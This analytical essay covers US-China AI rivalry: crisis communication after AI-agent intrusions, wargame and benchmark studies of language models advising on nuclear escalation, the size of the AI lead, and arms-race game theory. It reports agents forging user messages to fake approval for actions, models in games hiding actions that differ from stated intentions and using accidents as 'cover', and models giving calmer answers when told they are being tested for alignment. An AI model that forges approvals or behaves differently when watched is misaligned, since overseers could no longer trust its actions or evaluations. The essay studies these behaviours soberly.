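Huxiu reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control between February and 9 August, including 306 in July. Most did no real damage, but in some cases agents forged messages from users to make it look as though somebody had approved an action. Such forgeries would make crisis communication harder. If an agent got into a Chinese port's computers after forging an approval, the American logs would show a person authorising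 the intrusion. An honest American official might read them and wrongly conclude that the intrusion was deliberate, or give them to China as proof of innocence and instead convince China of American guilt.

The victim of an intrusion also has to find out where it came from. Defenders can see an IP address, but it may belong to a rented server in a third country. If they correctly trace the AI agent to an American company, they still don't know whether the company's staff, a customer, a thief or the US government gave it its task. The US government would also be unsure about several of these possibilities when China called.

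The two governments can take a week to sort this out if the agent is copying files. But if it is switching off a power grid, the defenders will disconnect what they can and assume the worst until someone gives them a reason not to.

### What a denial is worth

Giving them a reason is hard because guilty and innocent callers will say much the same thing. Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters.

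In a hypothetical set of 200 intrusions, 100 are deliberate and 100 are accidental. A victim that cannot tell which kind it is facing starts with a 50% chance of a deliberate attack. Deliberate attackers deny responsibility 90% of the time, and innocent parties always do. Of the resulting 190 denials, 90 come from attackers, so a call in which the other side denies responsibility lowers the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50% to 47%.

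Now suppose some callers also hand over the agent's logs and shut it down. Attackers do all of this 10% of the time, because it exposes their methods and ends the operation, while innocent parties do it 80% of the time. Of the 90 callers who do all of this, 10 are attackers, so the chance of a deliberate attack falls to 11%.

If this became the normal procedure, an innocent government with a good reason to keep its logs secret would look guiltier because other governments had been more open. The callers who issue a denial without evidence would now consist of 80 attackers and 20 innocent parties, so the victim should put the chance of a deliberate attack by any one of them at 80%, much higher than before the call.

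The starting suspicion also matters:

| Chance of a deliberate attack before the call | After a denial, before the victim knows whether evidence will follow | After a denial with logs and a shutdown | After a denial when the evidence never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 3% | 50% |
| 50% | 47% | 11% | 80% |
| 80% | 78% | 33% | 94% |

In a quiet month, evidence can nearly rule out a deliberate attack. During a standoff over Taiwan, Chinese officials might start out believing there is an 80% chance that the attack was deliberate, and the same evidence would lower that to one in three. That is probably still too high for a commander to relax, but it may be low enough to justify waiting another hour.

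These results depend on how differently attackers and innocent parties behave. If attackers learned to fake convincing logs and gave up an intrusion once it had served its purpose, they might provide the evidence 40% of the time. The chance of a deliberate attack would then fall only from 50% to 33%. It would also fall only to 33% if, instead, innocent parties were so secretive that only 20% of them provided the evidence.

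Innocent parties also have good reasons to keep their logs secret. An agent's logs can contain its instructions, the tools it used and the weaknesses it exploited to get in. A foreign intelligence service could look for the same weaknesses elsewhere, or use the instructions to work out how to mislead the agent. The logs of a military system could reveal what its sensors can detect and what makes it open fire. A government might reasonably prefer being suspected of one intrusion to giving its main rival all of this information.

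Shutting the agent down reveals much less. The victim can see the activity stop on its own network, and an attacker who stops has to give up whatever the agent was still doing. A partial log would also help. If it lists only what the agent did inside the victim's systems, the victim can check it against its own records while learning little about how the agent works. The two governments could agree in advance that the caller is expected to share this much and that neither side should draw conclusions from what the log omits. None of this would prove that the original intrusion was an accident, but it would help the victim clean up.

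### AI advice that favours force

The other danger is that AI systems which analyse a crisis for a government push its leaders towards force. Even when humans make the decision, models could influence which options reach a leader and how good each one looks. No government admits to letting a language model decide on war, and the United States and China have both promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Researchers have studied this danger by having language models play leaders or advisers in invented crises.

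In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five AI models act for countries in a wargame. All five escalated in some form and in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The most escalatory model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback. This suggests such training reduces escalation, though one model is weak evidence.

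The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and simulated the same game with language models. The models' choices matched the experts' in many respects, but they could be more aggressive and changed considerably when the scenario was altered.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and much more violent game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

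At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and a model had chosen it in just one of those cases. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Nuclear threats did not work well, as opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. In games with one, it won 75%, and its median peak on the game's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. A government that had tested the model only on slow crises would have been badly misled about how it would behave in a fast one.

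Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. Two of the three all-out wars started when GPT-5.2 chose an extreme move short of all-out war and an accident escalated it. Players sometimes reasoned that the misunderstanding could be useful. One reasoned that its accident could "provide cover" for a deliberate escalation, and another that looking unpredictable might be an advantage. Human leaders could be tempted in the same way. A hotline can correct a misunderstanding only if the government that caused it wants to explain, and during a confrontation that government may prefer to leave its rival frightened.

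Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint when they asked models single questions instead of running a game. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, varied them to make 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model selected nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

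The models were also inconsistent. All five runs of the same escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks a model only once would not see that its answers vary.

The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since the two countries have different nuclear policies and some answers cited those policies.

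### What the games cannot show

Payne's 95% is higher than the benchmark's 2% partly because Payne counted games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon at any point, while the benchmark counted single answers. The rules of Payne's game also contributed. The player who escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so models that escalated were partly doing what the rules rewarded. A real leader could gain territory this way and still be left governing a ruined country.

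Small changes in a prompt's wording can also have large effects on a model's answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average rating was 20.7. When the prompt began with an extra sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and it fell for every model.

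The sentence also changed the models' apparent priorities. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. Chupilkin attributes this mainly to the models giving less weight to success and public support, rather than more to civilians. A defence ministry that tests a model for safety may therefore see calmer advice than its officers will get, although the scores are weak evidence of how any of these models would respond in a real crisis.

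Even the language of a question can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same position in a game and changes only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. American and Chinese officials would presumably consult their models in different languages. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model may answer differently when the war is presented as real.

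The evidence has other gaps. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and Payne's study covered only 21 games and used models that newer ones have since replaced. Military users would also give a model their own documents, instructions and tools. A war would start with what a general does with the model's advice, and no experiment of this kind can show that.

These studies are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting wars. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, defends simulations on similar grounds. It argues that nuclear theory rests on a few historical crises, and that running many simulated ones can expose assumptions worth re-examining. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the "95%" figure as a forecast.

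None of the experiments shows whether a call would help, and the benchmark could not have shown it. Its multiple-choice answers left out private messages to the other side and requests for more information, so a model could not recommend calling Beijing.

A call would probably help somewhat, because a leader can learn something from it. Nobody would need to say that an AI system was responsible, and quite possibly nobody would know. The other government would see only a threat or a movement of forces, and could ask what it was for. If a model's output led the American president to believe that Chinese ships were gathering to attack, and the Chinese president said they would leave on Thursday, the Americans could wait to see whether they did. The president's staff should also run the question through the model several more times and ask a person who has not seen its answers, because a leader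 who is confident in bad advice may not think of calling anyone.

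## How long an AI lead lasts and what it buys

When Scott Bessent warned that nothing would matter if China won the AI race, he was assuming that one country could keep a lead long enough to use it. In late 2026 the best American models are probably six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. No comparable public figure exists for how well each country's armed forces use AI, although a lead there would matter most in a war.

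### The lead in the best models

Researchers measure the gap between models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some compare scores directly, while others calculate how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the second method with an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it for hacking skills alone.

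The table also includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute (reported by NDTV), the American standards agency NIST (reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia), and an online analysis, *How far behind are open models?* The last two rows come from Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Several rows compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because most of the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

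| Comparison | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese and American models | 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| The same index, open-weight and closed models | From January 2026 | 4 months behind on average |
| NIST's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| Seventeen benchmarks, open-weight and closed models | May 2026 | 4–6 months behind on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
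| AI Security Institute, Chinese open-weight models | 2026 | 4–7 months behind, against 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 months behind |
| LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model | September 2026 | 81.1 against 83.4, or 3% lower |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 47 against 65, or 28% lower |

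The last two rows are two months apart, but China looks nearly caught up in one and far behind in the other. Both leading models can do most of the tasks in LiveBench, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. The gap looks bigger when measured by marks lost, since DeepSeek's model lost 14% more than Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up, and American companies had meanwhile released better models.

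Percentages are even less informative on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers. Huxiu concludes from a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%, that the gap has almost disappeared. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that the better model wins about 55% of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage difference without changing how often either model wins.

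Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen, which probably explains some of the difference between scores on public and private benchmarks. The Chinese company Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But a joint assessment by the American and British governments put K3 about six months behind in hacking, Chris McGuire said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations.

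A lead is easier to interpret in months than in scores, but the number of months can be misleading when progress speeds up. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead and then doubles its pace, while its Chinese rival continues as before. A year later, the Chinese model is as good as the American one was nine and a half months earlier, so the usual method gives that as the gap. But at its own pace, the Chinese company would need another 19 months to reach the level the American company has by then.

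Around the start of 2026, the lead may have shortened in months while the gap in scores hardly changed. In Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about nine points more than DeepSeek V3.2, and an American model had reached DeepSeek's score more than seven months before DeepSeek did. In 2026, according to Epoch AI, an eight-point gap between closed and open-weight models amounted to only four months. If the index kept the same scale, the lead shortened mainly because the leading models were improving faster.

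These comparisons use publicly available models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often delay releasing their best models, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. Eight or nine months is therefore a reasonable guess for the true gap, though outsiders know little about China's unreleased models.

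### The lead in computing power

The 16-fold American advantage in computing power includes the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which ChinaTalk cites. In production the advantage is about 50 to one, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from a charity that gives career advice. China cannot buy the Dutch machines that make the most advanced chips, and it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. (The American advantage also depends on factories in Taiwan, so a war over the island could destroy much of it.)

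IFP estimates that 16 times the computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. A very large lead in chips therefore produces a fairly small lead in models. By the same estimate, a rule that halved China's computing power would widen the gap by about three months.

The newest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips in data centres outside the United States. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so most of the rule's effects have yet to appear.

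Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers to rent it abroad. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if it lost all overseas access. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Even if K4 were as close to the American frontier at release as K3 was, Moonshot's best major model would be three months older on average with a 12-month cycle than with a six-month one. But the estimate comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cut-off, and Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe.

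Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects such defences to slow Chinese companies' smaller updates first, and the chip rule to do more damage to the long training runs behind new flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

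In the longer run, the rule could make China less dependent on American chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, and Paul Triolo expects it to be clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs. One weakness is the links between chips, where Huawei's own network technology has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but he expects Chinese companies to be harder to cut off later.

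### How a lead shrinks

If 16 times the computing power should produce a 13-month lead, Chinese companies have been making up about half of it. Many researchers think they do this through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. IFP estimates that distillation is worth about six and a half months, the equivalent of four times as many chips. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's best model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic has accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

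Others think this exaggerates the importance of copying. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed results.

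Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If IFP is right, Chinese companies should fall noticeably further behind over the next year. But they have ways round the defences. Anthropic can hide a model's reasoning but not the code the model writes for a customer, and a copier can run that code to see if it works. The Business Times' source said Moonshot has also turned to models from Google and Meta.

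A follower saves money even without copying any answers, because it can skip the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research computing budget on the final training runs of released models, and much of the rest went on finding out what would work. Epoch AI also reports that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. They had little public information to go on, but they knew it could be done.

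Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. The heads of Moonshot and of Tencent's AI research both returned to China from the United States, but they are exceptions. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Stealing a model would be faster, but the thief would still need chips to run it and skilled people to build the next one.

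Open weights mostly narrow gaps other than the one between the United States and China. Because Chinese companies publish most of their best models, India, Iran and the PLA can all have a model that is months behind the best American ones. American companies can also study the Chinese models.

A country that catches up by copying may not overtake the leader. The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who can go as fast as the boat but depends on it for speed. The companies would need other advantages to take the lead.

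### How a lead may grow

The best evidence that a lead could grow comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research and saw no major bottleneck to further progress.

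Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The company's measured progress had only doubled, so such impressions are a poor guide to the overall speed of progress.

At 1.9 times the old pace, a seven-month lead is worth about 13 months of progress at the old pace. If Chinese companies speed up equally once they have equally good models, they will stay seven months behind while the difference in ability grows. Chinese companies may already be starting to speed up. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026), which warns that distillation could pass on the ability to speed up research along with a model's other abilities.

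American companies are trying to keep their methods secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Secrecy should help for a while, but it cannot hide that the speed-up is possible.

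### From better models to better armed forces

The Cipher Brief reported after Trump's visit to Beijing in May that armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle, so a lead of a few months means very little to them. Before a US destroyer's crew could rely on a model nine months better than anything in China, engineers would have to connect it to the ship's sensors and weapons and test it on misleading data, and the crew would have to learn when to ignore it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that most programmes stall between the prototype and a system that troops trust.

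Many military AI systems also stop working when an enemy cuts their connection, so a small model that runs on board a drone over the Taiwan Strait could be more useful than a more capable one hosted in Virginia. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons. In March, the Army began a project to develop AI that can work without reliable communications.

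Recent wars support this. In Ukraine, both armies have repeatedly changed their drones' software and radio links to get around jamming. One of the most effective solutions was to control drones over a long fibre-optic cable, which requires no AI. In early 2024, Ukrainian forces had good Western intelligence and modern targeting software but too few artillery shells, which contributed to their loss of the town of Avdiivka. Israel used AI to pick targets in Gaza against an enemy with nothing comparable, and the war still lasted two years. During the war with Iran, a slightly better chatbot might not have misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, but proper checking would have caught the mistake anyway.

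None of these armies had AI far beyond its enemy's in every respect, so the wars provide little evidence about superintelligence. They are better evidence about AI leads of today's size.

Under its concept of "multi-domain precision warfare", the PLA would use AI to find weak points in American forces and then strike them with units from several services at once, according to a 2023 Pentagon report described by Asia Times. But the PLA has found it hard to get its services to work together. Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. AI might help such officers, but they would also struggle to notice when its advice was wrong.

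It is unclear which country is ahead in military use of AI. China can draw its technology companies into military work more easily, and the PLA has started using DeepSeek in its medical system. Researchers linked to the PLA have published work on distilling models without being detected, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The United States has much more experience in combat and joint operations. Counting drones or software contracts would not settle the question, because it would not show how well units use them.

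### When a few months could be decisive

For a lead of some months to give a decisive advantage, four things would have to be true:

- The leader's AI would have to become far better than its rival's in that time.
- The leader would have to turn it into working weapons or operations before the rival caught up.
- The leader's government would have to recognise its advantage and be willing to use it.
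- The rival would have to be unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, or give in despite being able to.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads by American estimates, some of them on submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose it had 100 hidden launchers and American AI gave each attack on one a 95% chance of success. On average five launchers would survive, and if the attacks succeeded or failed independently, the chance of destroying all 100 would be under 1%. A 90% chance of destroying them all would require a 99.9% success rate for each attack. Missile defences might stop some of the missiles from the surviving launchers, but a single warhead can destroy a city. The president would also have to trust a plan that nobody could fully test in advance.

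A lead of a few months could still be enough if AI took over nearly all AI research. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. The leader could use a program that breaks into computers as soon as it was ready, without having to build a new fleet. It might first sabotage the rival's AI laboratories, which would extend its lead from months to years and give it time to develop ways of finding submarines or stopping missiles. That would answer the objection that armed forces take years to absorb new technology.

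The argument is coherent, but it goes well beyond the evidence. METR measured only a doubling, at one company. The rival would probably notice the sabotage and could threaten to use its remaining nuclear weapons, or repair its systems and disconnect them from outside networks. A government might still surrender a disputed island after losing its power grid, even with its missiles intact, but that would be a limited victory.

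### The four claims that nobody can win

This evidence best supports the claim that rivals soon copy any lead. Despite years of chip controls, Chinese companies have mostly stayed within a year of the American frontier. But the United States still leads, and better defences against distillation and the chip rule could together extend that lead in 2027.

The claim that the race has no finish line has held so far, because neither side has reached a point from which the other could not recover. Whether it remains true depends mostly on how much further AI speeds up its own development. The rivalry could still be long if AI doubled the pace, but a sustained tenfold speed-up might produce something like a finish line.

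A mistaken belief about the gap between American and Chinese AI could be as dangerous as a real one, so measuring the gap is little help in judging whether each side's gains make both less safe. Secrecy about unreleased American models makes such mistakes more likely.

The figures also don't show whether the winner could control what it built, but they suggest it would have less time to find out. A company that makes two years' progress in one year has half as much time to study each new system before building the next, and with a rival seven months behind, it has a reason not to take longer.

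## How the arms-race framing affects decisions on restraint

A rival close behind gives a government a reason not to slow down. Talk of an arms race can make that reason seem stronger than it is, by exaggerating what the winner would gain or by persuading each side that the other will never hold back. In simple models, this can trap two governments in a race that both would rather avoid. There is much less evidence that the words alone have changed what governments do. Most decisions that American officials defended in 2026 by citing China also had other causes, and fear of China has also led to new controls on AI.

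### A game with one disputed number

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race towards some dangerous kind of AI or hold back. To use invented numbers, each gets 3 if both hold back. If both race, each gets 1, because they take large risks and neither gets ahead. A state that holds back alone gets 0. The main dispute is over what a state gets if it races while the other holds back.

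| What a state does | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, and the winner keeps the prize | 4 | 1 |
| Races, and the winner shares the danger | 2 | 1 |

If a state scores 4 for racing alone, 3 when both states show restraint, 1 when both race, and 0 for showing restraint alone, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both states reason this way and end up with 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

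Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because a system that escapes human control would also harm the country that built it. If the rival is 60% likely to hold back, holding back is worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.6. At 40%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. The two are equal at 50%, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. This version is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

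If the payoff from racing alone is 2.5, a state needs to be about 67% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. At 2.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Above 3, racing is the better choice even if the state is certain that its rival will hold back.

The arms-race framing is a claim about that number. When Donald Trump says that the race has a winner and a loser but no second place, he puts it well above 3. Katzke and Futerman, who think both governments would prefer mutual restraint, put it below 3 for superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two American officials who distrust Beijing equally could still disagree about restraint if they put this number at different values.

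Communication matters far more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, an American president who completely believed a Chinese promise to hold back would still do better by racing (4 instead of 3). In the stag hunt, a message that raises the president's confidence in Chinese restraint from 40% to 60% changes the best decision. But the president would need some reason to believe the message besides the message itself. A government that secretly plans to race would send the same one, because it also does better if its rival holds back (2 instead of 1).

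Talk of a race can also lower each government's confidence that the other will hold back. A Chinese official who hears Scott Bessent's remark that "China won't pause" may reasonably conclude that the United States won't pause either. In a stag hunt, each government would then have good reason to race even if neither had wanted to. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection also think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

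Bessent's warning that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins affects a different value, the 0 assigned to holding back alone. If that outcome were worth −5, a state would have to be 86% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, even if racing alone were worth only 2. A leader could therefore accept that the winner shares the danger and still race for fear of being the only one to hold back.

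The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the general version of this reasoning in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they have little to lose from being exploited and little to gain from exploiting others, when mutual cooperation is very beneficial and mutual hostility very harmful, and when each expects the other to cooperate. He also thought the security dilemma was milder when defence had the advantage over attack and when a state could tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

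AI meets that last condition poorly, because software that finds security flaws can be used to repair them or to break in. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against attacks using Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, The Epoch Times). He may well be right, but to Beijing, that defence would look much like a bid for dominance. The competition that can result fits Jervis's "spiral model", according to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*.

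### Cutting corners to finish first

States also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. Each team has some level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

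The teams also have a level of "enmity" towards each other, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bessent's claim that nothing would matter if China won corresponds to an enmity very close to 1.

Suppose two teams are racing to build AI, neither knows its own or the other's skill, and skill varies by about as much as a team can gain by abandoning safety. A team that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by about one point. At full enmity, the benefit of that extra chance is proportional to how safe the team's AI would be. But giving up the point also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The benefit and the added risk balance when safety has fallen to 50%, so half of all races end in disaster. At an enmity of 0.75, a third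 do. At 0.5, none do, because winning is no longer worth the added risk. With five teams at full enmity, 80% of races end in disaster.

Knowledge makes things worse. These are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give for two teams under the same assumption about skill:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
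| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does a leader that learns its rival is close behind. This might seem to count against telling a rival anything about one's AI. But American and Chinese developers already know a good deal about their own abilities, so the last two rows are the relevant ones. With these numbers, sharing does no harm between bitter enemies and helps between milder ones. (If skill matters much more than cutting corners, sharing can increase the danger.)

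*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. Low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, as in the two versions of the game above. But secrecy about capabilities is harmful in this model, because it makes it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The models probably differ on secrecy because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot agree to slow down, and so do not need to know whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

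Hostility is also dangerous in a third model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In this model, a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile state that is close behind will cut corners to gain an advantage. China is close behind, so the model suggests that the two governments should worry about how hostile their relationship becomes as well as the size of the gap.

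If talk of a race makes officials more hostile, all this becomes more likely. None of these models includes speeches, so we need empirical evidence to tell whether such talk has that effect.

### Experiments and polls

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race game in pairs. Players repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

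The data supported none of the researchers' main hypotheses, which they had published in advance. People in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. But in the fullest statistical models, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

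This supports the idea that people race because they see others racing. It does not show that the language matters, since every player was given the same description. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries.

The most relevant experiment on language is an older one from June 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). They randomly assigned people to read no further message, a message that the United States should invest to stay ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or a similar warning with an appeal to use AI for the good of the world. The message about staying ahead quoted a leaked government memo comparing China's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. The war warning quoted Elon Musk, and the appeal quoted Stephen Hawking.

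All respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race", and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The shares below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

| Message | Agreed with more military AI | Disagreed | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
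| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| An arms race risks war | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| The risk of war, with an appeal to the common good | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Each group had about 500 people, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military AI by 27%, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The effect was much smaller than that figure suggests. The 27% is presumably the fall in the average score, from about 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, since the share who agreed dropped by only three points.

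A more serious limitation is that every participant, including those who got no further message, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore compares different arguments about an arms race, and cannot show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned one. It also took place four years before ChatGPT, when most people had thought little about AI. Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to one question barely predicted answers to the other.

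Some evidence suggests that a rival's behaviour matters more to the public than a slogan does. A 2018 Brookings survey, cited by the Center for the Governance of AI, found that respondents were divided on using AI in war but more supportive if adversaries were developing it.

More recent polls suggest that Americans care about leading in AI but will give up some of the lead for safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI considered leadership more important, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that this worry comes from general views of competition with China. A year later, 43% told Pew that leadership was extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans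 and 34% of Democrats. The two surveys used different scales, so the lower figure does not show that Americans care less about leading than they did before.

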